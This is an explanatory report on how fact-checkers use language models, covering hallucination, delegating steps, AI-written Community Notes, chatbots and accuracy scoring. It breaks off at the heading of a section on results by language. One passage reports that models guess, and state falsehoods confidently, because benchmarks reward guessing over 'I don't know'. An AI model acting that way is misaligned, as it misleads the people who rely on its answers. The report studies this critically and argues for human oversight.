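# Language Models as Assistants to Human Fact-Checkers: Risks and Responsible Use

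## What fact-checkers do and how they use language models

Fact-checkers compare public statements with the available evidence and publish the result. A *claim* is a statement about the world that someone can check, such as "unemployment fell last year", rather than an opinion, such as "the minister is a disgrace". The conclusion of a check is the *verdict*. Some organisations give it as a label on a scale, such as "true", "half true" or "false", and others write it out in a sentence or two. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which takes a yearly census of the field, counted 437 active fact-checkers in mid-2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026).

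Many fact-checkers now work with *large language models* (models), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a prompt. Fact-checkers use them to find claims, gather evidence, translate, draft and, in some projects, propose a verdict. Models do this work quickly, but they can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and publishing a false statement defeats the purpose of fact-checking. Fact-checkers therefore need to decide which steps a model can take while a person stays responsible for the result, and what that person has to examine before relying on the output.

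### One claim, from choice to correction

In late March 2026 Gregor Poynton, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, posted a video claiming that one in six Scots were stuck on a National Health Service (NHS) waiting list. Full Fact's check, *Labour MP’s claim that one in six Scots are ‘stuck’* (2026), shows the stages of fact-checking well because the calculation behind the claim is simple and its mistake is easy to miss.

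Someone first had to decide that the claim was worth checking. At Full Fact, a British charity, one person follows the morning interviews and others take turns reading newspapers, websites and social media. Its own AI tools also search for claims, especially repeats of ones it has already checked. According to Full Fact (2025), the choice depends on how prominent the claim and the speaker are, how often people repeat the claim, and how much harm it could do. Repetition alone was enough reason to check the one-in-six figure. Full Fact had noted in an earlier check that the leader of Scottish Labour and the prime minister had both used it, and that the *Daily Record* appeared to have printed it at face value.

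The next step is to find where the number came from. Under the process in Full Fact's *How we fact check*, researchers first establish exactly what the speaker means, including any underlying assumption, then ask the speaker for a source and offer a right of reply. Poynton had not answered by the time of publication, but the party had explained the figure months before. It had added up the outpatient list (559,742), the inpatient list (158,436) and the list for diagnostic tests (142,747) as they stood on 31 March 2025. The total was 860,925, or 15.5% of a population of 5,546,900, which is about one in six.

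The arithmetic is right, but the figure counts waits, and one person can be waiting for both an outpatient appointment and a diagnostic test for the same complaint. Public Health Scotland, which publishes the statistics, estimated that 578,804 individuals, or one in ten, were on at least one list for a new outpatient, inpatient or day-case appointment on 28 February 2026. Writing for the agency, Heald (2025) explains in *How many people are waiting for NHS treatment in Scotland?* why no exact total exists. Local health boards send some records with patient numbers, which can be used to identify the same person on two lists, but send others only as totals, such as 100 people waiting for a scan.

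Full Fact had also consulted the statisticians directly, which is the expert stage of a check. The statisticians had explained the double counting in an earlier reply. Full Fact later sent them the party's method but got no response before the earlier check appeared.

Scottish Labour objected, with some justification, that the official estimate is too low. The estimate leaves out people who are waiting only for diagnostic tests, mental health services or physiotherapy, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Full Fact therefore said the figure "isn't reliable" rather than calling the claim false. A one-word label would have left out most of its verdict, which also gave one in ten as the best estimate and warned that this probably misses some people.

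Organisations that use labels need a procedure for choosing one. PolitiFact, an American outlet, rates claims on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A reporter first gathers data and contacts the speaker and experts. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the reporter then suggests a rating and settles it with an editor. Two more editors join them, and the group compares how PolitiFact handled similar statements. The three editors then vote, and two votes are enough to decide. At Full Fact, which writes out its verdicts instead of using labels, a second researcher reviews every article before publication, and the director may also read politically sensitive ones.

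Fact-checkers' last step is to seek corrections from others and to correct their own mistakes. In February 2025 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, told the House of Commons that the government had inherited a waiting list in England with 7.6 million people on it. The list had 7.6 million cases, but about 6.4 million people. Full Fact's *Wes Streeting overstated the number of people on the NHS waiting list* (2025) records that the charity's AI tools helped to spot the remark and that the health department acknowledged the distinction, but Streeting did not issue a correction. Full Fact's *Widespread confusion over number of ‘people’ on NHS waiting lists* covers the same mistake in an editorial in *The Guardian*, which the newspaper amended. Full Fact also had to correct its own error in the Welsh data in that check.

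### Checking a newsroom's own copy

"Fact-checking" also refers to an older job. Magazines and some newspapers employ people to check articles before publication by calling sources and comparing quotations with the reporter's notes, so readers never see the mistakes they correct. iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, describes the newer practice as moving beyond correcting errors in established media to publicly scrutinising political claims.

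The difference affects how much work a human check takes. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. According to the article, this works because the check is easy for whoever did the work. A reporter who sat through the council meeting will notice at once if a machine-written summary has the vote wrong. Someone examining the one-in-six claim did none of the work behind it and has to reconstruct it, so a newsroom's good experience with checking its own copy is weak evidence about checking other people's claims.

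### How a model produces text, and why some of it is false

A language model builds its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses patterns learned from its training text to compute a probability for each token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) calls this next-word prediction and was an early warning to fact-checkers about the confident tone of the results. Developers train the model further to make its answers more useful and accurate, but the basic procedure does not include looking anything up.

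A *hallucination* is a baseless statement or reference that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another said it was a closed-end investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it didn't know.

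Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would produce them even if every training document were true. Their argument starts from a sorting task: take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half false, and label each one. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. The proof then links the two abilities:

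rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting

The full version of the bound subtracts two terms that are usually small. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model tells correct spellings from incorrect ones well and seldom misspells. It has no such pattern to work from when asked for a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text. These bounds describe a model before its further training, which reduces the errors.

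Hallucinations survive that further training largely because of how models are tested. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three marks, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and stated the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of either three or nine marks, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

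Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as a product of training and incentives. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, and a model that declines often enough need not state falsehoods. Under either view, current models guess, and the wording of an answer gives fact-checkers little sign of whether it is a guess.

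*Retrieval* is the usual remedy. Software searches the web or a database and puts the documents it finds into the prompt, so that the model's output depends on them as well as on its training. Fact-checkers need this because they check new claims. A model trained in 2025 could not have learned the waiting-list estimate for February 2026 in training, but it could find the estimate with a search tool. Poynter (2024) reported that Rakesh Dubbudu, founder of the Indian company Factly, told a 2024 conference that limiting a model to a curated collection of government press releases had largely solved hallucination. That seems too hopeful as a general rule, because the error analysis in *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 forerunner of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, also applies to models that use search and retrieval.

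Retrieval also depends on which sources the software can access. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that American state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. Election officials may post an explanation on Facebook or X, where the bot often cannot read it until a journalist repeats it elsewhere. Some evidence does not exist in writing until somebody asks for it. Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, reviewed the charity's past checks for the same 2024 conference and found that the vast majority had involved "brand new information". Full Fact asked Scottish Labour how it had reached its figure, and once the charity published the reply, a search tool could find it for the next check.

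Many models also write a *reasoning trace*, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. For the one-in-six claim, a trace might list the three waiting lists, add them, divide by the population and, ideally, note that the lists overlap. The model generates the trace word by word, just as it does the answer, and the answer depends on the trace, which is one reason writing out steps can help. But the trace doesn't record everything that determined the answer, and clear steps can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The party, for example, did its arithmetic correctly but calculated the wrong quantity.

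### Who makes the decision to publish

An *assistant* is a model, with its search tools and interface, whose output a person reviews before anyone uses it. *Full automation* means that a model reaches and publishes a verdict with no human decision in between. The difference is who decides to publish, however much work the model does beforehand.

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running a home-built program overnight on 82 photographs from X. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The program found that the shelf behind them held the game's Xbox edition, which the publisher had not scheduled for release until June 2005. The program ran unattended, but it was still an assistant because Caulfield treats its output as something that "requires human validation". It would have been full automation if the program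 had posted its findings directly. The glowing assessment of the 82 checks is Caulfield's own and does not include an error count.

DiResta's bot drafts corrections to election rumours for Community Notes, the scheme in which users of X write and rate notes on other people's posts. Several models sort the requests, write the drafts and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submission, and a note appears only if enough raters with differing perspectives agree on it. Chatbots for readers are harder to classify. The Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos runs one, Fátima, which answers questions from its audience, according to Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). Such a chatbot is close to an assistant when it passes on verdicts that an editor has already approved, but it is fully automated when it composes new ones.

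### Adoption, expectations and money

The best figures on how fact-checkers use language models come from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*. The network, part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, surveyed all signatories of its code of principles between 3 and 15 February 2026 about their work in 2025. It received replies from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of signatories, and 137 of them answered most of the questions below.

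Of these, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research and information gathering, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%; 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Half had formal guidelines. The survey asked about "AI tools" in general, so the figures are not limited to language models, and "research" could mean anything from summarising a PDF to proposing a verdict. The figures also don't measure how well the tools work.

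In the survey, 73% of respondents expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, up from 66.9%, while the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. Caulfield, writing nine months after the survey, predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated, batched process. These views may be closer than they sound, because a person who validates 82 machine-written checks over coffee could describe the machine's role as supporting or leading, depending on whether they consider the work or the decision more important.

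Financial pressure pushes fact-checking organisations towards AI tools. In the same survey, 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable (67.2%) or in crisis (8.8%). Revenue fell at 45.3% of them and 38.3% cut staff, after Meta, long one of the field's main funders, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Most organisations are small, and 61.7% have ten or fewer full-time employees. Jacobson reports that 30 outlets closed in 2025 and 10 opened. A team of six that has just lost a colleague has a strong reason to adopt a tool that saves an hour per check, although 48.9% of organisations also named high costs as an obstacle to using AI. These teams are also the least able to recover from a serious mistake, and 20.4% of organisations faced legal action over their journalism in 2025.

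## Choosing which steps to give to the model

A team that wants to use a model should start with steps where a person can quickly see a mistake and undo it before it does harm. Spotting possible claims and proofreading a finished article both fit this description. Proposing a verdict usually does not, and most fact-checkers keep that step for people. Mike Caulfield instead expects the model to carry out the whole check and a person to validate the result.

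### How mistakes show at each step

| Step | What the model does | How a person can catch a mistake | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting claims | Ranks statements by how much they deserve a check | Skip poor suggestions; read a sample of the rejected statements | The team wastes a little time, or misses a harmful claim |
| Matching | Links a new statement to an earlier check | Compare the two statements | The team accuses someone of repeating a claim they never made |
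| Translation | Puts a post, speech or document into the team's language | Ask someone who reads both languages | The team checks something the speaker did not say |
| Evidence search | Writes search queries and suggests documents | Open each document; search separately for missing ones | The verdict rests on incomplete or irrelevant evidence |
| Extraction | Takes figures, dates or passages from long documents | Find the passage on the original page | A wrong figure enters the calculation |
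| Proposing a verdict | Weighs the evidence and suggests a conclusion | Repeat most of the reasoning | The team publishes a false verdict |
| Drafting | Turns notes into an article | Compare every sentence with the notes | The article states things that nobody established |
| Editing | Suggests corrections to a finished article | Look at each suggested change | An error stays in, or a change alters the meaning |

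Even within one step, some mistakes are much harder to notice than others. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes software that monitors newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records, labels the topic and speaker of each claim, and scores how likely the claim is to be worth a fact-checker's time. According to the newsletter News Machines, the score depends on whether a claim affects many people, whether it is specific and measurable, and whether it is a personal experience or a prediction, which nobody can check. A fact-checker can simply skip a trivial claim near the top of the morning list, but nothing on the list shows that the software has ranked a dangerous claim too low. The team can find out how often this happens only by reading some of the claims the software rejected.

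*Matching* means finding out whether someone has repeated a claim that the team has already checked. Full Fact's software turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This method alone often confused different people or places, as it might with "one in six Scots" and "one in six Londoners". Full Fact therefore added a component that recognises names and trained another model to estimate the likelihood of a match.

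A person still has to check the results, because real matches are rare. News Machines reports that about 10 million comparisons a day produce only dozens of real matches. If the software wrongly reported a match in one comparison in 100,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. Rejecting a false alarm takes seconds, but acting on one could mean asking an MP to correct something they never said. The person also has to notice when the earlier verdict is out of date, as a verdict on waiting lists will be once new statistics appear.

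Translation errors are unusually easy to miss, even though the work seems routine. A translation can read fluently when "waits" has become "people", the same confusion that was behind the one-in-six claim. Anyone who reads both languages would notice, but teams depend on machine translation most when they have no such reader. For *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations, some of whom said that the tools worked well in English but poorly in local African languages. A team can reasonably use a machine translation to decide whether a post deserves attention, then have a speaker of the language check the translation before the team quotes the post.

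When a model searches for evidence, a reader can discover an invented link by opening it, but the results don't show which relevant documents the search missed. The searches can still be very useful. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees had trained a model to write search queries, often in languages the fact-checker did not speak. Writing them by hand would have taken hours, and the fact-checker might still have missed some terms.

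Extraction is easier to supervise if the model gives the exact words and the page they came from, because a person can then check an extracted figure against the original in seconds. Full Fact uses a model to help track about 300 promises by the British government, with a system that finds relevant documents, extracts information and builds a timeline of progress. Summaries need more care, because a reader has to go through the whole document to find out whether the summary left out something important, such as a warning about double counting.

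A wrong verdict can look exactly like a right one. A model might add the three Scottish waiting lists correctly but wrongly label the claim "true". To find the mistake, an editor would have to ask what the lists count, which is most of the work of the check. Mistakes from earlier steps, such as a mistranslated word or a missing document, can also make a wrong verdict look well supported.

When a model drafts text, any sentence may claim slightly more than the notes support. Drafting can also introduce loaded language. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, describes a quiz that a newsroom circulated for feedback. An economics journalist pointed out that "working capital" was a controversial concept that opponents of the wealth tax used as an argument. Someone checking the quiz against a set of facts could easily have missed the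 problem, because the term was not false.

Editing reverses the roles, with a person writing and the model looking for mistakes. One interviewee in Wolfe and Mitra's study had built a small app to catch misspellings and geographical errors. Another described a Sudanese newsroom's plan to have a model look for inaccurate assumptions in finished articles. An editor can dismiss a false alarm in a moment. If the model misses an error, the article is no worse than before, provided the editors still read it as carefully as they would without the tool. This makes editing a good place to start, as long as the model suggests changes instead of silently making them.

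Giving a step to a model saves time only if checking the output takes less time than doing the work by hand. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees said that even when ChatGPT answered a question, the team could have found the answer just as quickly themselves, and would have double-checked ChatGPT's answer anyway.

### Where fact-checkers draw the line

Fact-checkers' views on this changed little between 2023 and 2025. In Wolfe and Mitra's interviews, conducted between October 2023 and January 2024, every participant regarded human review of AI-generated content as non-negotiable. Two said that 90% accuracy would not be enough. At that rate, a team publishing ten checks a week would average one error a week, and another participant said that "it's hard for us to come back from a big mistake".

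Participants' willingness to use a model depended on who produced the content and who verified it. They generally accepted one model checking another's work on low-stakes tasks, such as improving the prompts for a larger system. They welcomed models that wrote search titles or turned articles into audio, which saved time even with human review. They disagreed about other uses in which a model writes and a person verifies, because checking could cancel out the time saved or devalue the person's role. Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024), in *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, found similar caution among 17 professionals at four Nordic organisations, who saw AI as an "enabler" rather than a complete solution.

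Models were much better by the time Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers, from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries, between May and September 2025. The team's two papers, *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) and *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), both draw on these interviews, so they should count as one body of evidence. Some organisations had built their own systems or public chatbots, but participants still described models as tools within a process that people led, and one said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". Participants reported hallucinations, uncertainty caused by randomness in models' answers, difficulty tracing sources and uneven performance across languages.

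Fact-checking organisations' written rules match what their staff say. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports on a comparison of interviews with the guidelines of 18 organisations. The guidelines require human oversight and accountability, and often prohibit automated content production. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, requires its analysts to cite original material instead of AI summaries and has several human editors review any AI-assisted work.

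Full Fact asks models who is making which claims in an article, or whether two claims have the same meaning, because the text given to the model contains the answer. It never asks them "Is this claim true?", because the answer depends on knowledge of the world and on reasoning. David Corney, a senior data scientist at Full Fact, says in JournalismAI's case study *Full Fact* that the charity leaves "the actual fact-checking" to people because AI is "not very good at that". Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* adds that people write every fact-check and fully verify any AI-assisted research before using it.

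Full Fact published its reason in February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Part of the reason still holds, because no search tool can find an explanation that a political party has not yet given. The accuracy of models' verdicts is a separate question, and researchers have tested it directly. For example, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims.

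The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong in daily work, but weaker evidence about who should decide on a verdict. Fact-checkers have a professional interest in the answer, and Fengler notes that their insistence on human responsibility also defends their authority. They may still be right, but even a strong consensus among them cannot settle the question without evidence of how well the alternatives work.

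Bozkurt and colleagues also propose their own division of labour, in which users flag posts, then AI makes an initial classification and decides who should examine them. Volunteers handle simple claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, while professionals investigate claims that are complex, highly contested or potentially harmful. This leaves difficult verdicts to professionals, but the AI makes an important decision early on. If it sends a dangerous medical claim to the volunteers as a simple one, no professional will see the mistake unless a volunteer passes the claim on. The proposal allows volunteers to do that, and a team using it could also have a professional read a sample of the claims classified as simple.

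### The case for letting the model check first

Caulfield starts with the quality of the results. After a couple of hundred practice items, the program ran overnight on 82 photographs, and Caulfield judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". One post, for example, showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The program traced the picture to a photograph taken on a film set in Melbourne and published by *PerthNow* in February 2023, in which Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. Cena holds the same paper in both pictures, and the truck's taillight, the white car and the pattern on the wall all match.

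Caulfield also argues that most fact-checking repeats earlier work. A fact-checker can spend an hour on a claim before finding that someone else has already checked it. Many of the 82 results relied on earlier checks, sometimes of the same photograph ten years before, and Caulfield regards this as normal and valuable. A program can search for those checks overnight and have the evidence ready for a person in the morning. On this view, fact-checkers keep their jobs but supervise batches of machine-made checks, which finally gives them a way to deal with the volume of false material online.

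The amount of material that goes unchecked supports this argument. Andrew Dudfield told a conference in 2025 that Full Fact's tools were detecting perhaps half a million checkable statements a day, and News Machines reports that the charity has 15 full-time journalists. Even if each completed one check a day, they would cover 0.003% of those statements. Most of the rest are true, trivial or repeated, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But some are false and harmful, and people who object to machine-made verdicts have to count the harm from those claims as well as from machines' mistakes.

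The Cena photograph shows why a team should not classify work by step alone. A verdict is usually the hardest output to verify, but anyone could confirm the one the program proposed here by comparing the two photographs. Delegating a verdict is much safer when the evidence for it is public, linked and quick to inspect, as it is in many checks of old, altered or wrongly captioned images. The one-in-six claim could not be checked so quickly, because somebody had to work out what the party had added together and why the total was misleading.

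Caulfield's test is limited evidence. Caulfield built and graded the program, chose which results to show, and did not compare the program with a person working on the same images. All 82 items were photographs, so the test shows little about how the program would handle statistics or legal claims. The program also could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark in many AI-generated images, so it had to find other evidence that the picture of Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez was fake, even though the picture carried the watermark. Caulfield added SynthID checks to a couple of other results by hand, which took about thirty seconds.

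Validation could also become the bottleneck. If a person needed 15 minutes to open the links and confirm each result, 82 checks would take more than 20 hours, or over two working days. That might still be far quicker than investigating 82 photographs from scratch, and Caulfield says the program saves hours. But a team that runs a batch every night would soon have more results than it could review, and would have to leave some unpublished or check each one less carefully.

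The two sides disagree most sharply about how much of the work is new. Caulfield says most fact-checking repeats earlier work, whereas Dudfield found that the vast majority of Full Fact's checks involved new information. Both could be right about their own material, since old photographs circulate for years, while a minister's misleading statistic may be new. A model has much less earlier work to find when the claim is new.

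Language models can make major errors about claims that nobody has fact-checked yet. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their article on it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Every model that made this mistake corrected it after Full Fact's article appeared. In several other cases the models also changed their answers, citing Full Fact, but some errors persisted.

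The trial does not provide an error rate, because Full Fact did not report how many answers it collected. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's checks were already searchable, so the results cannot show how the newer models would have handled the claims when they were new.

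A popular shortcut is to compare the suggestions of two AI systems and double-check the facts wherever the answers differ, as a journalist in *The GenAI Catch-22* did. This will catch some mistakes, but Grok and ChatGPT agreed about the Ryanair picture, so a journalist comparing those two would have missed the fake window.

The evidence supports giving models more of the work than Full Fact's rule allows, at least for repeated claims and for images whose origin a person can confirm quickly. It does not support doing so for new claims on which nobody has published evidence, or for verdicts that depend on how an editor interprets an ambiguous statement. Caulfield and Full Fact both want a person to examine the result before publication. In practice, they differ on whether that person should investigate the claim first or start from the model's answer. People who start from an answer may miss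 its errors.

### Notes that AI writes and volunteers rate

In Community Notes on X, by contrast, bots can draft notes and human volunteers rate them. Since 2025, X has let outside developers run these bots, called AI Note Writers. According to Columbia Journalism Review, any user who has a verified phone number and email address and is not already part of the programme can create one, and X cannot see how the bot works. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reports that the bots "must earn the ability to write notes" and can lose it. Volunteers rate the bots' notes under the same rule as human-written ones, which requires agreement across viewpoints.

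Bots have quickly become important contributors to X's Community Notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because R Street's is an average over seven months and includes notes that X never displayed.

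*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on quality. Their program took posts that users had flagged as potentially misleading. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a note was justified. It declined 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% for lack of evidence. When a note was justified, the program wrote one, checked its links, length and tone, and submitted it. Nobody approved the notes before submission, whereas DiResta approves each of her bot's election corrections.

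Between November 2025 and January 2026 the program wrote 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers and counted "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Among politically neutral raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

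X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human ones (18.0%). The bot could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score under X's formula. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many qualified for display was not statistically significant. R Street found that X displayed AI notes overall at more than double the rate of human notes. Part of that gap probably arises because bots, unlike people, can write notes only on posts that many users already doubt.

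Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and tone but did not find the notes more accurate. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. Among raters with criticisms, about the same proportion called the notes incorrect (24.0% for AI and 22.6% for people, a difference well within chance). These critics were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had corrected a joke, satire or an opinion. The ratings also measure what people with different politics find helpful, which may not be the same as what is true.

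The volunteers can stop a false note by rating it unhelpful, and X can withdraw a bot's permission to write. But no single person has to verify the evidence or take responsibility for the result. A fault in one busy bot can also appear in thousands of notes, while each volunteer sees only a few. Indicator raised the concern that a few hobbyists and researchers now hold power that the scheme was supposed to distribute widely. Keith Coleman, the X executive responsible for the scheme, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows people value them.

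X has since changed the human role again. In Collaborative Notes, which it began testing in February 2026, AI writes the first draft. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that only contributors with "top writer" status can request one. Other contributors can rate the draft and suggest changes, but according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026), the system determines whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. Volunteers can therefore point out an error but cannot correct it themselves.

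Professional fact-checkers have mixed feelings about community notes. One interviewed by Bozkurt and colleagues called them "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Participants valued the notes' reach and sometimes used them to find claims, but complained that they appear too slowly, especially on divisive subjects, and that nobody knows who wrote or rated them. They thought AI could help to draft notes and find existing fact-checks, but insisted on clear human supervision. X announced its AI writers in June 2025, in the middle of the interviews, so participants were mostly judging a new idea and had little experience of AI-written notes.

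### Chatbots that answer the public

Some fact-checking organisations, such as Snopes in the United States, offer chatbots that answer readers' questions directly. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) reports that developers at the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Nigeria work on Dubawa AI, which serves local media and the public. These services can reach people who would never read a long article, and they can operate in private messaging apps where fact-checkers cannot see what is circulating. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees said that letting people get reliable information in whatever form they wanted would be "an incredible leap forward".

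With a chatbot, the organisation has to do most of its checking in advance, by choosing which documents the model may use and when it should decline to answer. Staff can read the conversations later and correct the system, but by then a reader may have acted on a wrong answer. Community Notes gives volunteers a chance to reject a note before the public sees it, whereas the first person to review a chatbot's answer is often the reader who asked the question because they did not know the answer.

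An organisation can reduce this risk by limiting the chatbot to verdicts that its editors have already approved and sending other questions to a fact-checker. The chatbot could still match a question to the wrong verdict. Someone who asks about waiting lists in England might receive the verdict on Scotland, or one that was correct before the latest statistics came out. In a newsroom, a fact-checker would compare the two claims and reject the match within seconds. A chatbot can make that comparison easier for its users by showing the exact claim that the editors checked, the date and a link to the article.

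Fact-checkers disagree about public chatbots. Some organisations are building their own, while Full Fact warns that general-purpose ones cannot replace human judgement. *The GenAI Catch-22* reports that Norwegian news organisations tried to use chatbots in place of their usual quizzes for choosing a party, failed, and went back to the old format. They also cancelled most of their other plans for public-facing AI and turned to internal tools, where a journalist sees the output first.

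## How often model verdicts are right

Researchers measure how often a model's verdicts are right by giving it claims that professional fact-checkers have already checked and comparing its verdicts with theirs. Scores in these tests range from nearly useless to nearly perfect. They depend far more on what the model could look up than on which model was tested. A high score may only mean that the model found the professionals' verdicts and repeated them.

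### What the scores count

Suppose fact-checkers have rated 100 claims and a model then rates the same ones. The numbers here are invented.

| Fact-checkers' verdict | Model answers "true" | Model answers "half true" | Model answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| "Half true" | 3 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| "False" | 2 | 3 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 82 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match, here 5 + 4 + 65 out of 100, or 74%. A program that answered "false" every time would get 70%, only four points lower. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of research on models and fact-checking, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn that such scores can mislead when some labels are much more common than others.

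*Precision* and *recall* deal with one label at a time. The model called eight claims "half true" and the fact-checkers agreed on four of them, so its precision for that label is 0.50. The fact-checkers rated 20 claims "half true" and the model found four, so its recall is 0.20. Low precision means false alarms, and low recall means missed cases. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

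The F1 for "half true" is 0.29, closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. The F1 is 0.50 for "true" and 0.86 for "false". *Macro F1* is the plain average across the labels, here 0.55, and it gives the ten true claims as much weight as the 70 false ones. The program that always answers "false" would have a macro F1 of 0.27.

None of these measures reflects how serious a mistake is. Calling a dangerous medical claim "true" counts the same as calling a half-true budget figure "false".

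### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without Google

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, ran one of the first large tests. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each of the outlet's six labels. In one condition, the model saw only the claim, its author and its date. In the other, it could also write a Google query, read previews of ten results, and either answer or search again, for up to three rounds. The researchers removed PolitiFact's own pages from the results so that the model could not look up the verdict there.

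The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The easier test grouped "true", "mostly true" and "half true" into one category and "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire" into the other. Averaged over the six labels, search raised GPT-4's accuracy on this test only from 75% to 78%. Much of its effect was to make the model more likely to accept a claim. Accuracy rose from 71% to 85% on claims that PolitiFact had rated "true" and from 52% to 67% on "half true" ones, but fell from 69% to 56% on "mostly false" ones, which is not much better than chance.

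PolitiFact's definition of "mostly false" suggests why. The rating covers statements that contain an element of truth but ignore critical facts. Searching for the words of such a claim will easily turn up the true element, but the missing facts may be on pages that use different words.

On the harder test, which required the exact label, GPT-4 averaged 37% without search and 34% with it, compared with 17% for picking labels at random. With search, it correctly identified only 4% of "half true" claims. The two-category score doesn't reflect this weakness because "true" counts as a correct answer for a half-true claim, even though a fact-checker who published that verdict would need to issue a correction.

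Models may also remember a published verdict from their training text. Quelle and Bovet looked for a drop in accuracy on claims made after September 2021, when the main training data for both models ended, and found none. They suggest that later training had added newer knowledge. That training could also have included newer fact-checks, so the result does not rule out that the models remembered verdicts.

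### Results by language

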